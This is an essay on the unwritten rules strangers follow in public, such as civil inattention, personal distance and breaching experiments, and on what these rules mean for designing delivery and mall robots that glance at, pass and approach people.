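# Tacit rules of face-to-face conduct and what robots in public spaces must learn

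## The unwritten rules of behaviour among strangers

Strangers in streets, shopping malls, stations and lifts follow unwritten rules of conduct. They glance at an approaching person and look away again, walk around two people in conversation instead of between them, and can tell who is last in a queue that has no rope or sign. Sociologists and anthropologists began to describe such rules in detail in the 1950s and 1960s. The rules now also matter in practice, because companies run robots in the same places to deliver food, mop floors or talk to shoppers. A robot can keep clear of everyone it meets and still seem rude or baffling to the people around it. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots in a European airport and found that the machines were technically proficient but still disrupted the movement of passengers.

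### What makes a rule tacit

A rule is tacit when people follow it, notice when somebody breaks it, and have trouble stating it. For example, almost nobody who boards a bus with one passenger on it will sit beside that passenger, and it would alarm the passenger if somebody did. Yet neither the passenger nor the person boarding could say how full the bus must be before taking that seat becomes acceptable. Driving on the left in Britain is not a tacit rule, because it is written in law and any British driver can state it.

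The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel called such features of familiar scenes "seen but unnoticed", and Lehn (2017), in *Ethnomethodology*, describes the exercises he used to bring them into view. People see these features in that they rely on them to understand what is going on, but do not notice them because their attention is on something else. Garfinkel (1972), in *Studies of the routine grounds of everyday activities*, called them background expectancies and held that everyday attitudes rest on innumerable ones. If that is right, nobody will ever finish listing them, and a robot maker who asks people for the rules will get a short and misleading list.

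Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods by which people make their actions orderly and recognisable to one another. Its most important idea for robots is accountable action, which is action that others present can make sense of as it happens. A man who stops dead on a busy pavement and turns back will often pat his pockets or frown at his watch. The gesture lets the strangers behind him see him as someone who has forgotten something, rather than someone who is following them or about to collapse. Brown and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on walking, divide this skill into production, which is walking so that others can see what one is doing, and recognition, which is seeing what others are doing from how they walk. A robot needs both. It may have a good reason to stop, such as an uncertain sensor reading, but the people around it will still have to guess whether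 it is yielding to them or has broken down.

### Attention between strangers

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "interaction order" for the rules that govern how people behave in one another's presence. His *Behavior in Public Places* (1963) distinguishes focused interaction, in which people sustain joint attention to one activity such as a conversation or a card game, from unfocused interaction, in which they are merely present together, as in a doctor's waiting room. Most interaction between strangers is unfocused, and Goffman drew attention to how orderly it is.

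The best known of these rules is civil inattention, which means briefly noticing a stranger and then withdrawing attention, to show awareness without inviting contact. Goffman wrote that two people on a pavement may eye each other until they are about eight feet (2.4 metres) apart, settle by small gestures which side each will take, and then lower their eyes as they pass. The glance coordinates their movement and shows each of them that the other sees neither a threat nor a curiosity. *The social organization of (in-)attention* (Bergmann and Peräkylä, 2024) brings together Goffman's scattered remarks on the subject and stresses that people should neither stare at strangers nor ignore them. Looking straight through a person is therefore an offence, and a robot commits it whenever it gives no sign of having noticed someone.

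People also control how open they are to contact. Passengers in an airport waiting area are easy to approach because they look idle, and Bergmann and Peräkylä describe how these passengers turn their bodies aside or avoid eye contact to prevent an approach. A phone or laptop can serve as what Goffman called an involvement shield, something to be busy with. To respect these rules, a robot would have to read such conduct as a signal that people don't want contact, rather than as simple inattention. A woman bent over her phone may be well aware of the robot in front of her and be choosing not to deal with it.

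In *Relations in Public* (1971), Goffman distinguished a single, who is in public alone, from a "with", a group of people who are in public together and whom others treat as one unit. Members of a with can start talking to each other whenever they like, and a stranger who addresses one of them has to take the others into account. Pedestrians avoid walking through the middle of a with. Distance alone does not determine who belongs to one. Brown and colleagues note that two people some way apart may still count as together if onlookers can recognise them as parent and child. Adam Kendon used the term F-formation for a stationary group whose members face a shared space between them, and others generally stay out of that space too.

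Bergmann and Peräkylä add a case that Goffman's two terms don't cover. Spectators at a horse race share a focus of attention but hardly interact. Travellers looking at a departures board are much like them. Software that detects groups by looking for people who face one another would find no group there, but a robot that stopped in front of the board would stand between the travellers and what they were all trying to read.

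All this is informal description. Goffman worked from field observation, newspaper clippings and fiction. Bergmann and Peräkylä judge that he showed researchers what to look at but left no systematic theory for them to extend. That seems fair, and it is a reason to be cautious about turning civil inattention into a specification, since the eight-foot distance is one observer's estimate.

### Distance

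Numbers came from anthropology. Edward Hall coined the word proxemics for the study of the distances people keep from one another, and Hall (1966), in *The Hidden Dimension*, sorted those distances into four zones:

- Intimate distance runs from contact to 18 inches (46 centimetres).
- Personal distance runs from 18 inches to 4 feet (1.2 metres).
- Social distance, the zone of impersonal business and casual gatherings, runs from 4 to 12 feet (3.7 metres).
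- Public distance begins at 12 feet.

Hall tied the boundaries to what the senses and limbs can do. The warmth of another body marks the edge of the intimate zone. At about four feet one person can no longer easily lay hands on another, and at twelve feet an alert person has time to evade a threat. People do most of this sensing unconsciously, so they can say that somebody is too close without knowing how they can tell.

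Proximity also creates obligations. Hall observed that a receptionist who sits less than ten feet from a visitor is virtually compelled to make conversation, while one who sits farther away can keep typing. When people cannot keep their distance, they compensate in other ways. Passengers in a packed subway car hold still, tense the muscles where a stranger touches them and stare into space. The rule therefore concerns how involved people are with each other, which they regulate through posture and gaze as well as distance. A robot sharing a lift with five people cannot keep a minimum distance from them, but they would still notice whether it was considerate or intrusive.

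*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) offers a test of how well Hall's figures hold across countries, with answers from 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. Each participant saw a drawing of two figures on a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. The reported averages were 135.1 centimetres for a stranger, 91.7 for an acquaintance and 31.9 for a close person, an order consistent with Hall's work. The exact values are less precise than they look, because they match the intercepts of the paper's statistical models, which may differ from the plain averages of the answers and have standard errors above 20 centimetres.

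Preferred distances differed significantly between countries, but the differences did not match Hall's division between "contact" cultures, among them the Arab countries, and "non-contact" ones such as those of northern Europe. Saudi Arabia appears among the countries with the largest preferred distances in Lifehacker's summary of the results, along with Romania, Hungary, Turkey and Uganda. Sorokowska and colleagues found that temperature and sex predicted distance from strangers, while wealth, parasite load, population growth and collectivism did not. People in warmer countries accepted strangers slightly closer, by about 0.8 centimetres per degree of mean annual temperature, and women wanted nearly 4 centimetres more distance than men.

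The study is of limited use for robots because it recorded what people said they would prefer, not what they did, and because it asked about conversation, which is a poor guide to how near a stranger or a machine may pass on a pavement. Preferences also change. *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (2024) compared two cross-cultural surveys, one from before the pandemic and one from mid-2021, with nearly 14,000 cases between them. Preferred distances had grown by 54 percent, with increases in every country and for every type of relationship. A distance fixed in a robot's software in 2018 would have been much too short by 2021.

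### Breaking the rules on purpose

Researchers can study a rule that people cannot state by breaking it and watching how others react. Garfinkel made this a method, known as breaching. In his most famous exercise, he sent students home to act as if they were lodgers in their own families for between 15 minutes and an hour. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, the students were told to be polite and circumspect, use formal address, avoid anything personal and speak only when spoken to. Although no etiquette book would fault this behaviour, Garfinkel reported that in about four-fifths of cases the families were bewildered or angry, wanted to know whether the student was ill or in trouble, and accused the student of being inconsiderate or rude. They looked for a motive rather than concluding that the student had suspended a rule of informality.

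Garfinkel also had students haggle over goods with fixed prices. About a fifth of those assigned to do it once refused or gave up, compared with about 3 percent of those assigned to do it six times, and some were surprised to find that haggling could work. Dread of the first attempt had kept them from haggling, since they had never tested how a shop would respond. Garfinkel accurately called these exercises demonstrations, since they had no comparison group and relied on the students' own reports.

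In *Invasions of Personal Space* (1966), Nancy Felipe and Robert Sommer compared people whom a stranger sat close to with people nobody approached. In the grounds of a mental hospital, an experimenter sat about six inches from a patient who was alone on a bench, and moved along if the patient did. After two minutes, about a third of these patients had left, while none of the comparison group had. After nine minutes, half had left, compared with 8 percent of the comparison group. In a university library, an experimenter took the chair next to a student sitting alone and moved it even closer. Hardly anyone asked her to move, but within half an hour about 70 percent of the students had left, compared with 13 percent of those she had not approached.

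People's behaviour before they leave is less regular. Sommer, quoted in Design Observer's *Personal Space*, wrote that "there is no single reaction to someone's sitting too close": some people make defensive gestures, some shift posture or edge away, and they leave if these fail. *Invasions of personal space* (Demian, 1978) tested how well such signs could be predicted. The field experiment varied the sex of both parties and placed the intruder one, two or five feet away. It recorded glances, leaning, blocking gestures, turns of the head and shoulders, movement away and the time to departure. None of the predicted relationships appeared. The only effect of distance was that people showed a greater variety of these behaviours when the intruder was at one foot than at five. This suggests that it may be more useful to watch many gestures at once than to look for a single one that means "too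 close".

Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his experiments on obedience, studied the person who breaks the rule. New York subway riders assumed that seats go to whoever gets there first and that nobody asks for one. In the spring of 1972, ten of Milgram's students worked in pairs, one asking and one observing, with 14 requests each to make. John Sabini, one of the students, later wrote up the study with him. Luo (2004), in *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?*, tracked down several of the participants three decades later. When the student said only "Excuse me. May I have your seat?", 68 percent of 41 riders gave up the seat or slid over. About 50 percent did so when the student made the request in a written note. The share was about 40 percent when the rider first overheard the student ask a supposed stranger whether such a request would be all right, and also when the student held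 up a paperback and explained that it was hard to read standing.

Hearing a reason made riders less willing to give up their seats, probably because those who heard none assumed a serious one, such as illness, which the paperback ruled out. The askers' appearance would have made illness easier to believe. One former student told Luo that she had felt sick to her stomach, and she may well have looked it. Another turned so pale that the man he was addressing jumped up and put him in the seat. Milgram himself at first could not get the words out, and once seated he felt driven to act in a way that would justify the request. The first volunteer had promised 20 trials but completed only 14.

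So the rule held because people could hardly bring themselves to break it, even though most riders did not defend it. A robot has no such inhibition, so one that asks, blocks or interrupts will keep doing so. It also cannot rely on other people to correct it. The Psychologist reported that when Berger and Hevenstone staged littering in public, people reacted to nearly half of the acts in Switzerland and a third in New York. They intervened directly after 10 percent of the Swiss acts and 4 percent of those in New York, and most of the other reactions were head-shaking, muttering or quiet tidying up. Counting complaints about a robot will therefore miss most of its breaches.

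### Eight expectations

People who break a rule by accident usually repair it on the spot. Goffman described the short exchanges of apology, explanation and acceptance that follow a bump or a trodden foot, and showed that offenders who apologise demonstrate that they know the rule. The repair often comes in advance, as when a passenger who has to squeeze past a neighbour to leave a bus smiles, nods or murmurs "excuse me" (Kádár and House, 2020). *Interactional Rituals*, which gives this example, also points out that avoidance can itself offend. During the pandemic, people welcomed a tactful step aside but took an exaggerated leap out of the way as an insult. Robots that brake hard or swerve widely for every pedestrian may seem similarly insulting.

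The table lists eight such expectations. The reactions in its last column may indicate that a robot has broken one, but they don't prove it, since people also laugh and stare at a robot because it is new to them.

| Expectation | What it secures | How a robot might break it | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze: glance at a stranger, then look away | Awareness without an invitation to contact | Its "eyes" follow a person, or it never turns towards anyone | The person stares back, keeps checking it or turns away |
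| Distance: leave the room that suits the activity and the place | Freedom from unwanted involvement | It waits within arm's reach of someone on a bench | Leaning away, a bag pulled closer, an early departure |
| Approach: come into view and check that the person is available | The chance to decline | It comes up from behind and starts to talk | A startled turn, a raised hand, a quicker pace |
| Passing: show early which side one will take | Movement without negotiation | It changes side late or halts for no visible reason | People stop, sidestep twice or wait to see what it does |
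| Groups: go around people who are together | Undisturbed company and talk | It steers through the gap between parent and child | Talk breaks off, or the parent reaches for the child |
| Queues: join at the end and keep one's place | A fair order of service | It treats the line as an obstacle and stops near the front | A gap opens, and people exchange looks about who is next |
| Turns at talk: let the other finish, then answer promptly | Speech that both can follow | It talks over a reply or answers after a long silence | Repeated words, louder speech, laughter, people leaving |
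| Repair: acknowledge a breach by word or gesture | Evidence that the offender knows the rule | It knocks a bag over and drives on | Muttering, a glance at another bystander, a complaint to staff |

### Whose rules these are

Hall derived his zones by observing and interviewing middle-class, healthy adults, mostly natives of the north-eastern seaboard of the United States and many of them in business or the professions. He called the result a first approximation and said it did not represent even Americans in general. Later writers have often copied the figures without this warning. The experiments that followed have problems too. *A Multimethod Assessment of Personal Space* repeats a 1973 verdict that the data were "often inconsistent and ambiguous", and its own results show that some earlier findings depended on how personal space was measured.

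Goffman wrote about "our society", meaning chiefly the English-speaking middle class of his day. Bergmann and Peräkylä treat civil inattention as a modern, urban habit. In small communities people look at strangers with curiosity or unease, and a newcomer who gave each of them a half-second glance would seem cold. Bergmann and Peräkylä add that no one has written the history of the habit, so nobody can say with confidence how far it extends.

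Even within one city, the rules bind people unequally. Subordinates keep their distance from a superior, who may approach them at will. Hall retells how senior politicians stopped about thirty feet from John F. Kennedy once his nomination was certain, and waited to be invited closer. Men break civil inattention by making remarks to women in the street. Bergmann and Peräkylä, drawing on Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's work on staring, report that the stare was a tool of domination in racist societies. A model trained on recordings of common behaviour would pick up these patterns along with the courtesies.

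Disability can also disrupt the usual conduct between strangers. Goffman's *Stigma* (1963) examines people whose face, body or movements draw the attention that others normally withhold, and the effort both sides make to act as if nothing were unusual. A person with Tourette syndrome may shout or jerk without meaning anything by it. A blind pedestrian cannot exchange glances to settle who goes left, and a wheelchair user cannot sidestep. A robot that relies on exchanged looks and a quick step aside will fail first with these people, who are least able to compensate for its mistakes.

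## Gaze: a delivery robot that glances and looks away

Civil inattention seems like one of the easier rules to program, since it consists of glancing at someone briefly and then looking away. *Towards Civil Inattention through Gaze for Social Robot Navigation Scenarios* (Garcia, Gallo and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for delivery robots, which spend much of each trip passing people who have nothing to do with the delivery. Racca (2026), a member of the team, explains in an online note that some service robots fix people with a "death stare" to show that they have detected them, and that the team wants something less unpleasant. The team also hopes that passers-by will assume a robot that looks away is busy and leave it alone.

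The paper presents a design and a plan for evaluating it, but no results. No trial of the mechanism seems to have appeared since the paper's presentation in October 2026. For now, the evidence for it comes from earlier experiments with other robots.

### The sequence and its timing

When a person comes within range of the robot's sensors, the robot turns its head, or the eyes on its display, towards the person. Software then estimates which way the person's head is pointing and determines whether the person is looking back. If so, the robot turns its gaze back to where it is going and drives on as usual. If not, the software treats the person as unaware of the robot, and within a certain distance the robot slows down and leaves more room. Afterwards its speed and distance settings return to normal.

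Garcia and colleagues compare the cautious branch to what people do when someone staring at a phone walks towards them. They suggest that the extra room may itself work as an acknowledgement. Earlier robots looked at people for a fixed time, but this one would look until the person responded, so the length of the look depends on how fast the robot can detect a response.

People are sensitive to how long a gaze lasts. *Pupil dilation as an index of preferred mutual gaze duration* (Binetti, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) measured how long a direct gaze feels comfortable, and a follow-up, *Pupil response hazard rates predict perceived gaze durations*, gives the average as three seconds in a sample of 500. Gazes are shorter in real encounters; *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction* found that two people getting acquainted looked at each other's faces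 for about 2.2 seconds at a time.

Strangers who pass each other have even less reason to hold a look. *Implying social interaction and its influence on gaze behavior to the eyes* describes an experiment by Foulsham and colleagues in which people walking across a campus tended to look away from pedestrians as they drew near. When participants watched first-person video of such walks, they kept looking. A robot whose glances were timed from people watching recordings would therefore look for too long. *Robot Gaze During Autonomous Navigation and its Effect on Social Presence* (He, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the nearest figures for walkers, which come from research on obstacles. Adults look at an ordinary obstacle for 0.2 seconds and at one with stickers on it for 0.53 seconds, though the times for faces may well differ.

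A robot has little time to glance at someone and look away. In *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) drove a robot at 0.75 metres per second towards people, who walk at about 1.4 on average. The robot could detect a person accurately from four metres, and at those speeds the two meet in under two seconds. If the robot is to look away by Goffman's eight feet, it has about three-quarters of a second to look, detect a reply and look away again, but this robot's head took 1.5 seconds to turn. A robot could find people sooner with lasers, which Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020), in *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, used to track them from up to 20 metres. It is harder to tell from that distance whether somebody is looking at the robot.

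### When the robot misreads a look

The software can fail to detect that a person has looked back. The robot then keeps looking, which may seem rude or suggest that it wants something. Garcia and colleagues expect little harm, because the robot will typically look for only a few seconds before turning back to its goal. That seems optimistic, since a few seconds is about the longest look people find comfortable in any setting, and many times longer than a glance at an obstacle. The same error also triggers the cautious branch, so the robot stares at a person who has politely glanced back and then gives them an unnecessarily wide berth.

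The software can also wrongly detect a returned look. The robot then looks away and keeps its normal speed and distance beside someone who may step into its path. Collision avoidance still works, so the likely result is a fright or a sudden stop. Garcia and colleagues point out that people often forgive robots' mistakes more readily than other people's, and that distracted humans make this mistake too. But forgiveness doesn't prevent the fright, so a careful designer would require strong evidence that the person has looked back, even though this would make the robot stare more.

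Head direction is weak evidence that someone has noticed the robot. A person walking straight towards it is facing it whether or not they have noticed it, while someone else may see it by moving only their eyes. A blind pedestrian who faces forward would pass the head-direction test, and the robot would drive by at full speed. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) uses generous limits for a related purpose. It assumes that pedestrians can perceive things within ten metres and 90 degrees of their forward direction, and it requires the robot to lie within 60 degrees of their gaze. Such a rule can establish that the robot was in view, but not that the person looked at it, which a robot waiting for an answering glance must detect.

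People on their phones pose another difficulty. Some have not noticed the robot, and for them the extra caution is right. Others have noticed it and are using their phones to signal that they want no contact, but the robot would keep looking at them anyway. Research on pedestrians offers little help here, since *Civil inattention*, a study of how strangers pass one another, excluded people absorbed in their phones.

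Both errors are harder to avoid with groups. Garcia and colleagues designed the mechanism for one person at a time and suggest that, among several, the robot could look at whoever is most likely to cross its path. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation* gives the example of three people walking together, two of whom have the robot in view while the third is looking elsewhere. If the robot treats them as a with, as other pedestrians would, glances from two of them should be enough, but it may then drive too close to the third. If it waits for the third, it stares at a group that has already acknowledged it. Looking at just one member can also seem like an attempt to speak to that person. With several unconnected strangers, the robot would have to repeat the sequence for each, in a corridor where one encounter lasts two seconds. Garcia and colleagues cite research suggesting that civil inattention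 matters most in enclosed places with few people, so the robot may need less of it in dense crowds.

### Looking at the path or at the person

People look where they are about to walk, and others use this to predict their path. A robot with one head must use that head both to show its path and to acknowledge the person it meets, and the experiments suggest these two uses have different benefits.

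Hart and colleagues first studied how people respond to a human's gaze. In a busy university hallway in Texas, two of the researchers walked straight towards oncoming pedestrians while a third recorded what happened. The walkers looked in the direction they meant to take, in the opposite direction or down at a phone. Looking the wrong way caused far more trouble than looking at a phone. Across 220 encounters, the researcher and the pedestrian bumped, brushed or had to dodge each other 25 percent of the time when the researcher looked where she was going, 48 percent when she looked the other way and 28 percent when she looked at her phone. The paper's text reports a significant difference between looking ahead and looking at a phone, but its own counts contradict that, and the researchers probably swapped the labels of two comparisons.

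Hart and colleagues put an animated head on a monitor at the front of a wheeled robot. Each participant met the robot once, in a mock hallway 1.85 metres wide. At four metres the head turned towards the side the robot was about to take, and at 2.75 metres the robot moved there, too late for people to react to the movement itself. The robot always went to its left, against the North American habit of keeping right. In an earlier pilot without any signal, this had led to a conflict every time. Other participants met the robot with a strip of blinking lights as a turn signal instead of the monitor.

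*You Are In My Way*, by Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, describes a similar, later test in Naples with Pepper, a humanoid robot that can turn its head and point. All 33 participants passed the robot four times. It gave a different signal on three of the passes and no signal on the other.

| Signal | Experiment | Passes without conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking lights | Hart and colleagues | 0 of 11 |
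| Head on a screen turns towards the path | Hart and colleagues | 8 of 16 |
| No signal | Angelopoulos and colleagues | 10 of 33 |
| Head turns towards the path | Angelopoulos and colleagues | 27 of 33 |
| Head turns to the person, then towards the path | Angelopoulos and colleagues | 26 of 33 |
| Arm points towards the path | Angelopoulos and colleagues | 30 of 33 |

Turning the head clearly helped. But the Texas experiment was small, and the robot with lights had no face, so some of the difference may have come from having a face rather than from where the robot looked. In Naples, pointing did better than the simple head turn by only three passes. Pointing also requires arms, and participants rated it more awkward.

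Having the robot look at the person first did not help prevent conflicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues had expected it to help by drawing attention to the signal that followed. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the Texas study, cites a similar result from virtual reality, where eye contact with animated walkers did not help people work out who would go where. This makes sense, since a look at someone's face doesn't show which side the robot will take.

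The benefit of acknowledgement is in how people feel about the encounter. He and colleagues had 36 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, walk down a real hallway towards a robot, and showed simulated videos of the same encounters to 233 people online. The robot looked straight ahead, at the floor along its path, or briefly at the person. The glance lasted either 0.2 or 0.53 seconds, based on how long people look at obstacles. In the real hallway, people felt more noticed and safer when the robot glanced at them. They found the glance more natural only when the robot came out of a room in front of them and they had to give way. Some thought the robot seemed "rude" or "depressed" when it looked at the floor.

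The online results were less favourable to glancing. When robot and person passed in opposite directions, viewers rated the robot that looked straight ahead as safer and more natural than the one that gave the longer glance. Such passing is the most common occasion for civil inattention and one of the situations in which Garcia and colleagues plan to test it. He and colleagues concluded that the glance helps most when paths conflict. They found no general preference between the two durations because individuals disagreed. One participant felt that the longer look was "glaring at me", and another that the shorter one "felt like a glitch". A look that ends when the person responds might suit both participants, and this is the best argument for the proposal in these results.

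Senft and colleagues tried having a robot turn its whole upper body. They first had pairs of coworkers walk past each other in the narrow aisles of a mock shop in Japan, one playing a clerk and the other a customer. They noted what each person did in 54 passes. In 99 of the 108 cases, the person stepped aside, kept moving forward and turned their body just before passing, and the clerk usually turned first. A robot then did the same with 23 participants in an aisle 95 centimetres wide, turning 60 degrees towards each person about 1.8 seconds before they met. The participants rated it warmer and more likeable than a robot that kept facing forward.

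The robot was nearly round, so turning freed hardly any space, and people were responding almost entirely to the gesture. Some disliked it and described the robot as "monitoring" them, while others complained that the robot without the turn "didn't look at me". Garcia and colleagues cite the smiles and nods that a few participants gave this robot. Most participants ignored it, as they would other customers in a shop, which may be the better result for a robot meant to pass without involving anyone.

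### Eyes that do not see

People have to look at something to see it, and they cannot watch two places closely at once. Their gaze is therefore useful evidence of attention, because someone who turns away has largely stopped examining you. A robot's eyes need not be connected to its sensors in this way. Hart and colleagues state in the 2019 version of their study that the robot's gaze signal had no effect on its vision, and the robot in the mock shop tracked people by laser whichever way it faced. When such a robot looks away, it still measures where the person is and may also be recording them.

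On one view, this makes robot civil inattention a pretence, because the courtesy consists in withdrawing attention and the robot only averts its eyes. Passers-by who think it has stopped watching them will be wrong, and they may stop trusting its eyes once they learn how it works.

The other view is that human civil inattention is also partly a display. A pedestrian who lowers his eyes is still aware of the person passing, and the gesture mainly shows that he will not stare, speak or interfere. A robot can truthfully give the same assurance if its maker programs it to look at people only when its tracker has found them and to look away only when its planned path leaves them room. Some participants in Texas changed sides even though the animated eyes could not see.

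The second view is more convincing for getting past each other in a corridor, because people need to know what the robot will do and the display can show them. It does not answer the worry about surveillance. A robot that records people needs another way to tell them so, and its maker should not use averted eyes to suggest that it isn't recording. Hart and colleagues warn of the "Mona Lisa effect", in which a face on a flat surface seems to look at every viewer, so several bystanders may each think that a robot with a screen is staring at them. A physical head should reduce that problem.

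### What people owe a robot

People do not usually extend civil inattention to robots. Abe and Colombino (2024), in *Encounters with indoor delivery robots*, analysed video from an office building with a fleet of delivery robots. At first glance, people often seemed to treat the robots as social agents, but mutual engagement was very limited. Abe and Colombino attribute this to the robots' limited bodily and social presence. Outdoors, *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) found that most passers-by did not notice a robot. Most of those who did stared at it as they walked on, turning their heads to keep it in sight.

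There is a good case that the bystanders who stared did nothing wrong. Civil inattention spares people the fear and embarrassment of a stranger's stare, and there is no sign that a delivery robot feels either. It is also sensible to stare at an unfamiliar machine moving through a corridor. The company that put the robot there chose the encounter for the bystander, so a duty to glance back would add to the work people already do to accommodate robots.

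People arguably have some duty to glance at the robot because doing so helps coordinate movement. A glance takes almost no effort and lets the robot pass without slowing down, which benefits others in the corridor if it keeps traffic moving. Pedestrians expect the same of each other, whatever they think of the stranger. But this is at most a duty to the other people present, and it doesn't apply to anyone who cannot see the robot or has more reason to look elsewhere.

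The proposal does not depend on such a duty, because the robot drives more slowly and leaves wider gaps when nobody looks back. But if most people fail to notice the robot, it will spend most of its day driving this way. Garcia and colleagues plan to count how often a look goes unreturned, which would show whether people return the robot's glance often enough for the mechanism to be useful in an ordinary corridor.

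## Approach: a mall robot that starts conversations with passers-by

Garcia and colleagues' delivery robot looks away from people because it doesn't need to interact with them, but a robot that advertises shops must get strangers to stop and talk. Satoru Satake and colleagues tried this in a Japanese shopping mall with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels, and first published the results in 2009. Their journal article, *A Robot that Approaches Pedestrians* (2012), compares two ways of doing it.

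In the first method, the robot simply took the shortest path to the nearest person and began to speak from three metres away. About two-thirds of its approaches failed, even though three metres is within Hall's social distance and therefore not too close.

### Four ways to fail

Satake and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds. Some people were unreachable because Robovie is slow and headed for where they were, so they had moved on before it arrived. Hayashi (2012), in *Research on Communicative Tasks for Robots in Public Spaces*, capped the same type of robot at 0.8 metres per second, little more than half of ordinary walking pace and too slow to catch up with a pedestrian from behind.

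Other people were unaware of the robot and were looking elsewhere when it spoke to them. A third group was unsure. They noticed the robot and showed some interest, but did not answer because they could not tell whether it meant to talk to them in particular. The last group understood what the robot was doing and rejected it.

Only the last kind is a refusal. In the other three, the robot failed to do something people routinely do before speaking to a stranger, and the revised method is meant to add it.

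### Choosing a person and a path

The revised method begins while the person is still far away, at what Hall called public distance. Software classifies each two-second stretch of walking to distinguish people who are hurrying from those who are strolling or standing about. At a normal pace, a person walks nearly three metres in two seconds.

The software then predicts where the person will go. It matches their path so far to a cluster of similar paths taken by earlier visitors, and assumes they will continue in a similar way. Hayashi's robot used a cruder method, extending the last two seconds of movement in a straight line. That is good enough in an open plaza, but in a mall people turn off at escalators and shop doors.

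An approach works only if it escapes all four failures, so the planner scores each possible approach from its component probabilities. In simplified notation:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(notice) × P(understand) × P(accept)

Each factor is the probability that the robot avoids one kind of failure, given that it has avoided the earlier ones. P(reach) depends on the person's predicted path, because the robot has to get to some point on it in time to meet them. P(notice) is higher if the robot approaches from the front. P(accept) is low for someone in a hurry. Because the factors multiply, a single low one can make an otherwise promising approach likely to fail. For example, a woman strolling away from the robot is a worse choice than a slightly busier man walking towards it, even if she has plenty of time.

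P(understand) depends mostly on what the robot does at the end of its approach. Once it is within social distance, it turns its body to face the person, checks how they react, and times its response accordingly. It faces the person before speaking so that they have a chance to see that it is addressing them.

In the field trials, the simple method succeeded in 20 of 57 approaches and the revised method in 33 of 59. *A Robot that Approaches Pedestrians* reports these rates as 35.1 and 55.9 percent. The improvement is statistically significant, but with so few approaches the real gain could plausibly be between about 3 and 39 percentage points. The change at each step may have been modest. If all four steps were equally hard, the formula implies that the simple method would have got past each one 77 percent of the time and the revised method about 86 percent.

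The trials compared the two methods as wholes, so they can't show how much of the gain came from choosing better people to approach, how much from coming from the front, and how much from the turn of the body.

### How people ask to talk

Kendon filmed people greeting each other at social occasions and found that they follow a regular sequence. They catch sight of each other, exchange a first greeting at a distance, such as a wave or a nod, walk closer, and greet each other again once they are near enough to talk. The robot's search at public distance corresponds to the sighting, and its first words correspond to the close greeting. The simple robot skipped nearly everything in between, which probably explains why people were unaware or unsure. In the revised method, approaching from the front partly serves as the distant greeting, because the person can see the robot coming and has a few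 metres to look at it, look away or change course.

The comparison is limited because Kendon described people who wanted to greet each other, mostly in Western settings, while the passers-by had not come to the mall to meet a robot.

Goffman's rules for strangers fit the situation better. In his account, one person makes an opening move, usually with the eyes, and the encounter begins only when the other signals back. *Eye contact is a polite way to start conversations* (2004), a talk based on his *Behavior in Public Places*, stresses that this first signal is ambiguous. People use it to ask, without words, whether talking would be all right. Someone who doesn't want to talk can just not meet the other's eye, and neither has to admit that one asked and the other said no.

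The revised robot's turn towards the person works as such a question if the robot can read the answer. A person who turns towards it has accepted. One who walks on with eyes ahead has probably refused, but may not have noticed the robot. People on their phones pose the same ambiguity for Garcia and colleagues' design. A second attempt may be welcome if the person hasn't noticed the robot, but is pestering if they have politely refused. If the robot can't tell whether the person has noticed it, it should give up, because the worst result is a missed conversation about a shop.

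Goffman also held that people are usually obliged to respond when a stranger asks for their attention. Responding is partly in their own interest, since the stranger may be about to tell them that they have dropped something or that the bridge ahead is out. A robot delivering an advertisement benefits from this obligation without giving people the kind of news that justifies it.

Kendon's F-formation describes how people stand once a conversation is under way. Shi, Shimada and colleagues (2011) point out in *Spatial Formation Model for Initiating Conversation* that existing theories covered only this stage. They modelled where each party should be and what each expects of the other before anyone speaks, and found the model effective in an experiment with a robot shopkeeper.

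### Letting people make the first move

Security guards and shop assistants often have the opposite task of being easy to approach without approaching anyone. In *Friendly Patrolling*, Hayashi, Shiomi and colleagues (2011) gave Robovie a way of walking suited to this task, and Hayashi's thesis explains in detail how they derived it.

Hayashi asked two people who had worked as guards to walk around a plaza in Osaka for ten minutes at a time, either as if they had time to spare and wanted to be easy to talk to without getting in the way, or as if they were busy. The friendly walk averaged 0.8 metres per second and the busy one 1.3. On the friendly walk, the guards looked at people they passed, and when they were able to meet somebody face to face, they nearly always changed course to pass within three metres (9 of 10 cases, against 4 of 13 on the busy walk). In eight other cases, they followed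 somebody who could not see them and walked too slowly to catch up, which was also Robovie's first problem.

The guards passed people at an average sideways distance of 2.6 metres, began to look at them from ten metres away and slowed down just before passing. When the robot used the same figures, people in a pilot test felt that it was far away or had not noticed them. Hayashi attributed this to the robot's height of 1.2 metres and had it pass at 1.8 metres, look from seven metres away and slow down more noticeably.

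Thirty-nine participants then walked a set route past the robot six times each. It either patrolled in the friendly way or drove back and forth, along the participant's route or across it, and on each path it either looked at the person or kept facing ahead. They gave marks out of seven:

| Robot's path | Looks at the person | Stays out of the way | Easy to talk to | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
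| Along the person's route | No | 3.18 | 3.79 | 3.77 |
| Along the person's route | Yes | 3.69 | 4.77 | 4.59 |
| Across the person's route | No | 4.82 | 2.85 | 3.41 |
| Across the person's route | Yes | 4.72 | 4.10 | 4.13 |
| Friendly patrolling | No | 5.69 | 3.77 | 4.26 |
| Friendly patrolling | Yes | 5.85 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

Friendly patrolling kept the robot out of people's way, but it made the robot no easier to talk to than one that simply drove along their route. The look made the robot easier to talk to, by about a point on every path, and had no significant effect on whether people found it in the way.

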